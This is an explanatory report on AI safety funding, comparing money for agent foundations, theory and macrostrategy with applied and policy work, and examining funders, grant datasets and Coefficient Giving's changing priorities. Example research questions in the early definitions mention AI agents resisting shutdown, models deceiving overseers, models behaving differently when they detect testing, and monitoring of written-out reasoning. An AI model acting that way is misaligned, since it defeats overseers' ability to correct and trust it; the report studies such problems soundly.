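# Funding for foundational and philosophical AI safety research, compared with applied and policy work

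## Kinds of AI safety work and the funders behind them

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from future systems that their makers might fail to control. It includes mathematics and philosophy with no immediate use, experiments on the models that companies sell today, and advice on laws, treaties and institutions. AI companies fund their own safety teams. Most of the money for other work comes from a small number of philanthropic funders, and governments give considerably less.

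Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest of these funders. Its money comes mainly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving announced a $160 million grant, its largest ever for AI safety, to Resolution, an organisation with a large theoretical programme. By comparison, the Long-Term Future Fund, for years a main source of small grants to individuals, paid out about $35 million between 2017 and its closure in August 2026. Both figures come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest kept by Manifund, a platform where researchers publicly post funding proposals.

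### Where the lines run

Foundational research studies the basic concepts and mathematics of safe AI, and its results are meant to apply to systems that nobody has built yet. It includes several kinds of work that use different methods.

Theoretical alignment research aims to produce theorems or formal models, using tools from learning theory, complexity theory or game theory. A typical question is for which classes of problem the honest side would win a debate between two AI systems before a judge with far less computing power. Agent foundations is the branch that studies the decisions and goals of idealised agents and how they reason about themselves. Researchers there ask, for example, whether one can specify an agent that pursues a goal competently but has no incentive to stop its operators from switching it off.

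Conceptual research relies mainly on argument, without proofs or experiments. Researchers might ask how a model that deceives its overseers differs from one that is merely mistaken. Philosophical research is conceptual research that draws on academic philosophy, such as work on whose values an AI system should follow when the people it serves disagree about ethics. Macrostrategy is the study of which large-scale developments matter most for humanity's long-term future, including whether it would be safer for one coalition of states to reach advanced AI first or for several to reach it at the same time.

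Applied research means experiments and engineering on existing models, such as testing whether a language model behaves differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Policy work covers research, advice and advocacy on how governments and companies should govern AI, such as whether the law should force developers to admit outside inspectors before a release. Field-building pays for training, events and infrastructure that bring people into the field. Its typical questions are practical, such as how many mathematicians who finish a three-month mentorship programme are still doing safety research two years later.

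Real projects can be hard to sort by these definitions. One example is singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that uses algebraic geometry to explain how models with redundant parameters learn. In classical statistics, the complexity penalty for a model with d parameters, fitted to n data points, is about (d/2) log n. In a neural network, many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour, so the theory replaces d/2 with the learning coefficient, which is usually smaller and depends on the geometry around the best solutions. Proving results about that coefficient is theoretical work, but estimating it in a trained language model to see when new structure forms during training counts as applied, because it is an experiment on an existing model.

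Timaeus, a research organisation built around the theory, does both kinds of work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $276,000 for it as general support, without specifying which kind the money funds. ILIAD, a small funder, calls the alignment research it backs "foundational" and, according to Manifund, recently ran a call for theory-driven research on ReLU networks, a type of neural network common in practice.

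Research on the moral status of AI systems is hard to classify for a different reason. Whether a machine can have interests that count morally is a philosophical question, and tests of what current models report about their own states are applied research. Neither kind of work protects humans from AI, which is what many researchers mean by "safety". Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, still files AI welfare under AI safety, next to misuse and cooperation between AI systems. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, has kept a separate private fund for digital minds. The same philosophical work could therefore count toward the AI safety total at Macroscopic but not at Longview.

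Formal models of international agreements combine theory and policy. They use game theory to study treaties, for example to work out what sort of inspection would make it rational for two rival states to respect a cap on computing power. Modeling Cooperation, which builds such models, received a recommendation of $66,000 in the same 2025 round as Timaeus. The GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme that opened in September 2026, lists international agreements and verification among its interests, alongside loss of control and cybersecurity, and does not sort them by method.

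Funders draw their categories to organise budgets and staff, so a label often reflects the funder's other programmes more than the research itself. In 2025 Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced a $10 million AI safety programme for "foundational research". A later cohort consists of 21 projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. Most of these would probably count as applied under the definitions above. The foundation seems to use "foundational" to mean academic science as opposed to product engineering.

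### Forms that money takes

General support is money that the recipient may spend as it sees fit. A project grant ties the money to a described piece of work. An open call, or request for proposals, is a published invitation to apply, usually on subjects that the funder has chosen. One such call, the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, typically offers £50,000 to £1 million per project. Some funders also take general applications, on any subject and at any time. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, which introduced the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that general applications bring in projects that a funder would not have known to ask for.

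A fellowship pays a person for a fixed period. Schmidt Sciences, for example, is offering up to three fellows $160,000 each for 2027, with alignment among its priority subjects. In regranting, a funder gives individuals budgets to make grants at their own discretion. About 40 people do this through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculation Grants, with budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each.

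The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) makes grant recommendations through the S-process, which Andrew Critch, Oliver Habryka and Jaan Tallinn developed. Tallinn co-founded Skype and is the fund's main donor. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* explains that the "S" stands for "Simulation" because participants try out allocations in an app before they settle on one. Each evaluator states, for every application, how much the first dollar would be worth and how fast that value falls as the grant grows. The funder does the same for each evaluator. The software then distributes the budget in small amounts. Each amount goes to the evaluator the funder values most at that point, then to the application that evaluator values most.

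In an invented example, a funder has $160,000 to distribute through two evaluators, Ana and Ben. The funder rates the first dollar through Ana at 10 and the first through Ben at 5, and each rating falls in a straight line to zero when that evaluator has directed $200,000. Ana directs the first $100,000 alone, which brings her rating down to Ben's starting rating of 5. After that, Ben directs two dollars for each of Ana's because his rating falls half as fast per dollar, so Ana directs $20,000 of the remaining $60,000 and Ben directs $40,000.

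Ana now has $120,000. She rates the first dollar to an agent foundations group at 6, falling to zero at $120,000, and the first dollar to a model-testing team at 3, falling to zero at $60,000. Of her money, $90,000 goes to the group and $30,000 to the team, at which point she rates another dollar to either at 1.5. Ben thinks the agent foundations group is worthless and gives his whole $40,000 to a policy institute. The group still gets $90,000, but it would have got nothing under a rule that required both evaluators to agree.

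When several funders support the same project, they also need a way to split the cost. Habryka (2026) gives an example in *Lightcone Commons*, which launched a platform built on the same method. One funder wants a project to have $100,000, and a second wants it to have $150,000. They share the first $100,000 in proportion to their total budgets, and the second funder pays the remaining $50,000. If their budgets are equal, the first funder pays $50,000 and the second pays $100,000.

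The 2025 round shows that a minority of evaluators can secure most of an applicant's award. PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety, received $12,000 from the six evaluators on the fund's main track and $1,002,000 from the three on its "freedom" track. Of the total, $994,000 was a matching pledge, which the fund pays only as other donors contribute.

For work with no fixed deliverable, it is useful to distinguish grants by what the funder must believe in before paying. *Projects, People and Processes* (Karnofsky, 2017) sorts philanthropy into project-based, people-based and process-based approaches. A project grant requires belief in a plan, and a researcher who cannot predict which theorem will turn out to be true has only a weak plan. General support, longer fellowships and regranting rest on belief in a person or group, and they suit open-ended work much better.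 The S-process also suits it, because one convinced evaluator is enough and almost every entry in the 2025 list is general support. A broad open call can also work if its terms allow the research question to change.

Funding based on trust in particular people also has weaknesses. It favours researchers the grantmakers already know. It often needs a charity to receive it, although another organisation can sometimes fill that role. In the 2025 list, $202,000 for research led by James Payor went through the Good Forever Foundation. Funders can also lose trust in a researcher. In October 2026 the fund withdrew a recommendation to John Wentworth, an independent researcher it had also supported the year before, over public statements it found objectionable.

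### The main funders in late 2026

The private funding figures below are from Manifund, as of 1 November 2026. The UK institute's figures are from the British science ministry (DSIT, 2025), and the Alignment Project's are from the AI Security Institute, which runs the project.

| Funder | Source of money | 2025 | 2026, expected | Can a stranger apply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | $409M | $1B | Only to its open calls |
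| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M | No |
| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors it advises | $60M | $200M | Only in occasional calls; none open |
| Macroscopic | Own funds | $30M | $100M | By email, mostly without reply |
| Astralis Foundation | More than a dozen donors | no figure | $100M | No |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn; from 2026 also Dustin Moskovitz | $35M | $64M | Yes |
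| Lightcone Commons | Tallinn, Moskovitz, smaller donors and funds | $0 | $45M | Yes |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Several donors | about $15M | $40M | No formal route |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10M | $20M | Only in calls; none open |
| BlueDot Impact | Coefficient Giving and others | close to $0 | $11M | Yes |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Jan Beckers, a German investor | no figure | about $10M | Yes |
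| Manifund | Donors on its platform | $6M | $8M | Yes |
| Transformative AI Fund | Public donations | $1.2M (as Long-Term Future Fund) | $4M | Yes |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | £66M (2025/26) | £60M planned (2026/27) | Only through its grant programmes |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies, philanthropies | none awarded | £27M (first round) | Yes, when a round is open |
| AI Forge | US government (DARPA and NSF) | no figure | about $1.5M per award | US universities only |

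The private rows add up to roughly $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but neither total is very reliable. The 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, which is its allocation for catastrophic risks in general. Its 2025 figure comes from incomplete public grant lists. Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building, but the list for its whole AI fund shows $324.3 million. The real increase between the two years is therefore probably smaller than these totals suggest.

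Other figures in the table are even less certain. Manifund projected the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million from a statement that more than $130 million in grants was close to final, and the foundation has not published a list of recipients. Longview's $200 million comes from a recruitment page that Longview has since taken down. Manifund's own database records itemised grants, meaning payments of a stated sum to a named recipient, for only 9% of the Tactical Opportunities Fund's estimated total. The table also includes some funding outside AI safety. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) put the AI part of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $34.33 million at about $29 million.

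Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million, and BlueDot now makes grants itself. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Manifund reckons that such overlaps do not change the overall picture, which seems right for the totals. They matter more when counting independent sources of support, because Moskovitz's money funds Coefficient Giving, $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and part of Lightcone Commons.

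Manifund's table lists no public funders. Of those covered here, Britain's is the largest. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the institute's budget at £66 million a year, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that the British government added £120 million in October 2026, but did not state over how many years. The institute tests frontier models, so most of its budget pays for applied research by its own staff rather than grants. It funds outside researchers through the Alignment Project, which has made over 60 awards of up to £1 million each. The project's £27 million combines public and private money, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) attributes £5.6 million of it to OpenAI. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities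 Fund also back the project, so part of their spending may appear in two rows. ARIA, the British agency for high-risk research, is another backer, but DSIT's plan gives only its total budget (£184 million in 2025/26), without a separate figure for AI safety.

For someone without connections, the last column of the table matters more than the totals. The six private funders that take general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8% of the private sum. Coefficient Giving could in principle add a lot to that amount, but the calls it had open on 1 November were for training programmes, events and founders of new organisations, not individual research projects.

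## What grant records show about the division of money

These totals do not separate foundational research from applied and policy work, and funders' own grant lists rarely do either. Coefficient Giving kept a list called *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* under its former name, Open Philanthropy. The list puts a University of Texas project on AI safety and computational complexity theory under the same heading as the policy organisation SeedAI and a benchmark project at SecureBio, and gives no amount for the complexity theory project. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list has a purpose column, but the usual entry is "general support".

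To estimate the foundational share, someone has to sort the grants by research area. Several people have tried, with very different methods.

### How the datasets work

The most ambitious attempt is a public dataset on the history of AI safety, published in July 2026. It lists 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, such as the founding of an organisation, a major paper or a grant, and tags each with a year, an actor, a source and one of 18 research directions. It groups these directions into four families: foundations and strategy, technical safety, governance and infrastructure, and AI capabilities. The foundations and strategy family contains agent foundations and macrostrategy, but also forecasting and value learning (methods by which a system infers what people want), so it is broader than foundational research in the sense used here.

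The dataset includes 79 itemised grants worth $763.6 million in total. This sum excludes venture investments, pledges and organisations' annual budgets, because they are different kinds of money and partly overlap with the grants. Even one donor's total depends heavily on the method of counting. Open Philanthropy's itemised grants in the dataset add up to $176.8 million, while its annual totals add up to $304.5 million.

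An earlier overview of AI safety funding, last updated in January 2025, used the funders' grant databases to estimate AI safety spending in 2023 at about $46 million for Open Philanthropy, $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. The overview sorts money by funder, not by research area. The median AI safety grant was $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund. The average entry in the history dataset is $9.7 million, but someone who works alone on agent foundations is much more likely to have received a grant of around $25,000 than one of that size.

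Trace, which Manifund launched in August 2026, has far more entries. By 1 November it listed over 4,900 grants from more than 800 funders, worth $3.5 billion. *Announcing Trace* had put the total at $2.8 billion, so it grew by a quarter within three months. Trace draws on tax filings, funders' websites and disclosures by recipients. Where a funder does not report its donations, Manifund enters a best guess. Software assigns most of the cause-area tags, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. The tags separate AI safety from causes such as animal welfare, but they do not distinguish between types of AI safety work, such as theorem proving and model evaluation.

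*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) comes closer to a map of research areas. Its reviewers spent about two hours on each research agenda and recorded its papers, rough headcount and funders. For work on monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, they give a headcount of 10 to 100 and name OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as funders. Without sums, the funders' names do not show how much money an area receives, and a tenfold range in headcount is a poor substitute. In *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), the reviewers had hoped to help funders see how much money had already gone to each area, but conceded that this "proves to be hard".

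### Share of events, share of money, and dollars

People who say that foundational research has declined may mean its share of activity, its share of money or the total dollars it receives. The evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

The history dataset supports the claim about activity. Foundations and strategy fell from 67% of its events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, but those percentages represent 6 of 9 events and about 5 of 82. The number of foundations and strategy events hardly fell, while the number of other events rose from 3 to about 77. Some of that rise is due to the compiler covering recent years in much more detail. Foundational events even became more frequent per year, although the uneven coverage makes that comparison unreliable too.

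Agent foundations has almost no events after 2021, apart from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) deciding in 2024 to move from technical research to communications and policy. Macrostrategy accounted for 10 of the 27 events in 2013–2016, and its oldest centre, the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, closed in April 2024. These events show what organisations did but not what happened to the money, since a researcher who left either institute could have found a grant elsewhere.

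A research area can gain money while its share of total funding falls. If foundational research received $10 million of $50 million in one year and $20 million of $400 million in a later one, its funding would double but its share would drop from 20% to 5%.

Costs also differ between kinds of work. According to tax returns that the 2025 overview used, total expenses were 1.6 times the wage bill at MIRI and 3.3 times the wage bill at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on AI models. If two such organisations employed the same number of researchers at the same salaries, the one like MIRI would receive 33% of their combined funding.

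*Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from October 2024, gives nearly consistent yearly figures for one funder, Open Philanthropy. It excludes policy grants and sorts the remaining AI grants, mostly by grant title, into groups that include theory and empirical work. Excluding evaluations and benchmarks, technical grants fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. Theory shared the $10.8 million with interpretability, robustness, field-building and several other areas, so it cannot have received much.

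The fall since 2022 in funding for work other than evaluations is probably real but exaggerated. The analysis appears to project a full year from ten months of published grants, and an Open Philanthropy staff member replied that the website did not yet show every grant approved in 2024. Open Philanthropy has put its total for that year at about $50 million, compared with $28 million in the analysis. If the whole difference went to work other than evaluations, the fall would be about 50% rather than 83%. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, also wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back this funding for a year or two.

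The Long-Term Future Fund gave around $5–6 million a year through 2024 and $1.2 million in 2025, Manifund reports. The fund's grant database is incomplete for some years, but for 2025 it matches the fund's payout chart to the dollar. The decline was in small grants of every kind, not in one research area.

The records indicate that agent foundations and macrostrategy now make up a smaller share of events. Their share of the money probably fell too, because the field's total funding grew so fast, but no reliable data series confirms this. There is also no proof that the total dollars they received from all funders fell. The Resolution grant of July 2026 may well have reversed any earlier fall in funding for theoretical work in general.

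Policy work grew by all these measures. In the history dataset, governance grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $1.5 million in 2020, $10.3 million in 2022 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. Governance also accounts for 26 of the 82 events in 2024–2026. More than half of the increase in dollars from 2018 to 2023 had happened by the end of 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT only at the end of that November, so it cannot explain most of the increase, although the compiler describes an explosion after its release.

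The series also overstates the growth in governance funding. In 2019, Open Philanthropy committed $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Spread evenly, that is $11 million a year, so the $1.5 million recorded for 2020 cannot include it. With that amount added to each year, governance funding rose from $12.5 million in 2020 to $29.4 million in 2023, a little more than double, whereas the original figures show a twelvefold rise.

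Staff numbers also suggest that policy work has grown. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field had 620 full-time technical staff and about 500 non-technical staff in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The non-technical group, many of whom work on policy, therefore grew from 25% of staff to about 45%.

### How coding decides the result

The history dataset lists about $335 million in itemised grants for 2024–2026. It ends in June 2026, one month before Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution. Adding that grant brings the total to about $495 million, of which Resolution accounts for 32%.

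The coding of a single grant can determine whether the foundational share rises or falls. Suppose that foundational research received $10 million (an invented figure) of the original $335 million, or 3%. Coding the Resolution grant as foundational, because of the organisation's large theoretical programme, raises the share to 34%. The grant could also be coded as technical safety, which lowers the share to 2%. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) notes that Resolution merged with Timaeus, which experiments on trained models as well as proving theorems. Splitting the grant evenly between the two categories gives a foundational share of 18%.

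The total is also disputable. Manifund points out that Coefficient Giving's public database omits the Resolution grant and at least two others: more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. These three grants total at least $240 million, about as much as the database lists for the whole AI fund so far in 2026. Counting the Resolution grant but not Redwood's would bias the result toward theory, because Redwood is an applied organisation.

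| Money counted for 2024–2026 | Total | Resolution's share |
|---|---|---|
| History dataset plus the full grant | $495M | 32% |
| History dataset plus the grant's $108M base only | $443M | 24% |
| History dataset plus all three omitted grants | at least $575M | at most 28% |
| History dataset plus the full grant and Coefficient Giving's published AI grants for 2025 | $819M | 20% |

The last row assumes that the dataset contains none of those 2025 grants. Any overlap would make the total smaller and Resolution's share larger.

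Similar decisions affect the rest of the data. Field-building is the largest category in the history dataset, at $326.1 million, partly because it includes the £100 million British taskforce that became the AI Security Institute. Because the institute mainly tests models, the money could equally count as applied research, which would shrink field-building by more than a third. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists MIRI under agent foundations with 2024 as its year of closure, although MIRI stopped only its technical research that year.

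Funders' labels also cause disputes. *Thoughts on this $16.7M AI safety grant* questioned whether a university laboratory's work was worth the money. One reader objected that the grants had not paid for the work discussed in the post. Another thought it fair to call them AI safety grants simply because they came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI.

*SFF 2025 funding by cause area* makes such doubts visible by assigning each of 89 organisations to one or two cause areas and giving a minimum and maximum total for each area. The minimum counts only the clear cases, and the maximum adds the full amount of every doubtful one. The total for AI was between $28.2 million and $30.6 million, while the total for catastrophic risks other than AI and biological ones was between $30,000 and $292,000. A few doubtful cases matter much more in a small category, and foundational research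 was probably a small category in most years before 2026.

### Errors in the totals

The history dataset shows the Survival and Flourishing Fund giving $42.3 million in 2023 and $24.0 million in 2024, a fall of 43%. The fund's own chart shows $33 million and $41 million, a rise of 24%. Assigning the same round to different years could explain part of the discrepancy, but the two-year totals also differ, at $66.3 million and $74 million.

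The dataset also counts almost all of this fund's giving as AI safety money, including grants for biosecurity and other causes. The $144 million it attributes to the fund must consist largely of lump sums, because the fund recommended 88 grants in 2025 alone, while the entire dataset contains only 79. A grant to a small agent foundations group would not appear separately in such a sum.

Several government entries are announced budgets, which may take years to spend. They include £100 million for the British taskforce, £59 million for a programme at ARIA, C$50 million over five years for Canada's safety institute and A$29.9 million over four years for Australia's. At the dataset's exchange rates, these four total about $255 million, a third of all the grant money it covers.

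They also account for most of the evidence behind the compiler's conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, which newer records contradict. Coefficient Giving's published AI grants for 2025 alone total $324.3 million, nearly as much as the $339 million that the dataset attributes to governments across all years.

A single large grant can make annual totals misleading as evidence of a trend. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical safety rose from $6.6 million in 2016 to $43.2 million in 2017, but $30 million of the 2017 total was one general support grant to OpenAI. Without it, spending would have doubled to $13.2 million. The grant is also hard to classify, since OpenAI was building AI systems as well as studying their safety.

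The history dataset shows the funder's technical spending peaking in 2021, while *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* shows it peaking in 2022. Any single year is a poor guide to the funder's spending because some large grants cover several years, such as a 2021 grant of $11 million over five years to a Berkeley research centre.

The dataset lists $18.7 million in AI safety grants from the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The 2025 overview gives a total of about $32 million for February to August 2022, based on the fund's own grant database. Neither figure reliably measures what recipients kept, because many had to return grants from after 11 August and the fund may not have paid all the earlier ones.

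One of the fund's grants was clearly foundational. It gave Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell University, $1.5 million for research on alignment theory, which is 8% of the smaller total and 5% of the larger. The compiler also contrasts the $18.7 million with a launch pledge of about $160 million, but the fund supported causes other than AI, so the gap does not measure how much AI safety money was never delivered.

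Sums for individual research areas are the least reliable. The dataset has only $1.04 million for interpretability across all years. It omits the $2.6 million that Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, for interpretability research in November 2023. The compiler calculated that there were 37 times as many interpretability papers as the recorded funding would predict. Adding the missing grant cuts that to about 11 times. There is little reason to expect the sums for agent foundations to be more complete.

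### Money outside the records

AI companies do not itemise their safety research spending the way funders itemise grants. The 2025 overview estimated this spending for Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company. It multiplied the likely size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. The total was about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The team sizes were guesses, such as 10 to 40 people at Anthropic. The larger companies have grown so much since then that the estimate is almost certainly far too low today. The estimate does not separate foundational from applied research.

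Some philanthropic money is hard to trace. The history dataset lists $9 million for Longview Philanthropy across all years, although Longview directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025 alone. Coefficient Giving also makes unpublished grants, and Manifund has no total for them.

Grant records also leave out investments and donated computing power, which mostly help applied research. The history dataset's compiler found $268.5 million of venture capital in five safety start-ups, one working on interpretability and the others mainly on security. Coefficient Giving has also begun to invest in AI and biosecurity companies and, according to Manifund, expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. In October 2026, Nvidia committed computing power that it values at $250 million over five years to British research on the safety and security of AI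 agents. Theorists usually have no product to sell and little need for so much computing power, so counting this support would lower foundational research's share of funding.

Counting university salaries might raise the figure for foundational research. The 2025 overview put academic safety research that the main philanthropic funders did not pay for at $220,000 a year, counting only academics in effective altruism (a charitable movement with close ties to those funders), or at up to $64 million, counting other academics as well. A mathematician or philosopher with a permanent post can work on foundational questions without applying for a grant, and that work appears in none of these totals.

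## What the main funders say they want, and why they changed

Funders' own statements are better evidence of why they changed their priorities than grant records are, because a funder that had given up on agent foundations would make much the same grants as one that had found something more urgent. But funders also write these statements to attract applicants, staff and other donors, so each statement needs checking against the grants that followed.

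### Coefficient Giving's early bets

Coefficient Giving looks for causes that are important, neglected by other donors, and tractable, meaning that money has a clear way to help, and it restated these criteria in *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* (2025). When it began funding AI safety in 2015, the cause was clearly neglected, but how money could help was much less clear. In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), chief executive Alexander Berger recalls that the early grants felt highly speculative and that a lack of talent and "strategic clarity" held the work back. The organisation mainly funded training and young research centres, and gave grantees a lot of freedom to explore different approaches.

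These conditions suit foundational research, because if nobody knows which approach to AI safety will work, it is reasonable to start by paying people to define the problem. But Berger's own example of an early bet that paid off is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers through mentorship. It grew out of a student side project to which Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. MATS reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger chose MATS because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence about how the typical early grant turned out.

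### Good Ventures' withdrawal in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that working on so many subjects had "stretched us too thin", because each new one took its leaders' time and energy. It wanted to concentrate on fewer strategies that its leaders found more convincing. It also said that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made it.

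Good Ventures did not name the sub-causes, but Benjamin Todd of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a list that December in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. He had just evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He listed Republican-leaning think tanks, "post-alignment" causes such as digital sentience, outreach to high-school students, and the rationality community (a network around the online forum LessWrong). He counted MIRI as part of that community.

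Agent foundations was not on this list, but Todd mentioned it separately, among work that Open Philanthropy was not funding or not fully funding at the time. He gave "most agent foundations work" as an example of what Open Philanthropy had judged to be below its funding bar "for whatever reason". Good Ventures left its sub-causes because its leaders had limited attention, whereas on Todd's account, Open Philanthropy's own grantmakers judged the expected value of most agent foundations work to be too low. Researchers could answer the objection about expected value with better results, but not the one about attention.

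Todd was well informed, but he did not work for the funder and cited no source for this claim. The grants from early 2025 are consistent with it. Open Philanthropy listed $1.56 million for Timaeus and a separate grant for the complexity theory project at the University of Texas, so it evidently still funded some theory, but it listed no grant to an agent foundations group. The largest AI grant in that part of the list was $5.4 million for an AI governance programme at Oxford, about three and a half times the Timaeus grant.

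Todd also estimated how the exclusions affected organisations' funding, based on his own impressions rather than measurements. He guessed that most of the excluded organisations could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. In the round he had worked on, he estimated that they faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. For example, if Open Philanthropy would fund a project that produced 10 units of benefit per dollar, an excluded group would have needed to produce 15 to 30.

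Todd concluded that a higher funding bar leaves better opportunities for other donors, because good projects go unfunded. His suggestions for them included model evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, policy groups outside the United States, and Lightcone, which runs LessWrong. None was an agent foundations group. He thought some of the work Open Philanthropy had turned down might deserve money, but apparently did not consider any theoretical group an obvious choice.

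Good Ventures partly reversed its decision. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures, its main donor, would again consider recommendations on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy groups, and was open to some macrostrategy work case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a large change, because it was already directing more money from other donors. The announcement did not mention agent foundations, which fits Todd's account that grantmakers' judgement had been the obstacle there.

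Money was not always the main obstacle, even in areas that Good Ventures had left. In the forum post *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior grantmaker at the organisation, wrote that the funders he advised had millions of dollars, maybe tens of millions, available for right-of-centre AI policy groups. He said too few projects looked good enough, "despite years of searching". Outsiders can hardly check this claim, since funders rarely publish the proposals they reject.

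### The expansion of 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving's spending then grew very quickly. The first and last rows below come from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which it published in September 2026. The middle row comes from Berger's March 2026 letter.

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
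| Technical safety alone | $46M | $157M | no figure |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M by September |

Unlike Manifund, the September post counts only AI work in the $1 billion and treats biosecurity separately. If the post is right, the funder's AI commitments in these areas will nearly triple in 2026.

Technical safety grew faster than the rest in 2025. If the two sets of figures are comparable, its share of the total rose from 27% to 45%. Berger explains that better AI models had made experiments more useful. In early 2025, his colleagues concluded that funding and talent had replaced "useful research paradigms" as the main bottlenecks. A call for proposals followed, and the technical team made more than 200 grants that year.

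This is almost the opposite of the 2015 diagnosis, and it weakens the argument for foundational research, which mainly produces new paradigms. An agent foundations researcher could reply that a method developed on today's models may fail on much more capable ones, and that finding out in advance requires theory. Berger does not address that objection in the letter.

In 2025 Coefficient Giving also lost three conceptual researchers, Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Tom Davidson, who were among its longest-serving staff on big-picture AI strategy. Berger took it as a good sign that other organisations, such as Forethought and METR, could now host such work, but he wanted researchers who could turn it into decisions about grants. He saw a large gap between a good theoretical paper on how AI labour could help with safety and a funding plan. He named rebuilding an AI research team as a possible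 priority for 2026.

Berger's letter was a poor guide to Coefficient Giving's spending even six months ahead. He warned in March that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026, because staff might spend their time setting up organisations that could grow later. But in August alone, it committed $352 million to technical safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

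In the September post, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking gives two main reasons for the speed. The first is that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, given rapid progress in capabilities, AI agents that write code, and the revenue growth of AI companies. The second is that new donors may be coming. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive now could prepare them to use much larger sums in two years.

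Two of the grants in the post support mathematical work, although short timelines would normally count against foundational research, since a theory that takes ten years to develop would come too late. Resolution receives $160 million, more than the funder gave to technical safety in all of 2025, and Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman's institute, which aims to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety, receives an initial $10 million. Together, the two grants put up to 17% of the planned $1 billion into theory, depending on how much of Resolution's work counts as theory. The post also argues that most of Coefficient Giving's work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took longer. Only one team, led by Claire Zabel, plans specifically for short timelines.

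The size of these grants fits the second reason better. A funder that wants the field to absorb much more money needs organisations that can spend it, such as a large theoretical institute. Most of Coefficient Giving's catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million date from 2026. They include the Redwood Research grant and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

Limited staff time also favours large grants. The post describes staff time as the main limit on the funder's impact, although a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Tsimerman's grant took 12 days from the first conversation. A $50,000 grant to an unknown theorist could easily take as long to investigate as a much larger grant to a Fields medallist. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its programme for career development and transition grants to BlueDot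 Impact, moving further away from small grants to individuals. Theorists who can found or join a large institute have therefore gained much more from the expansion than those who work alone.

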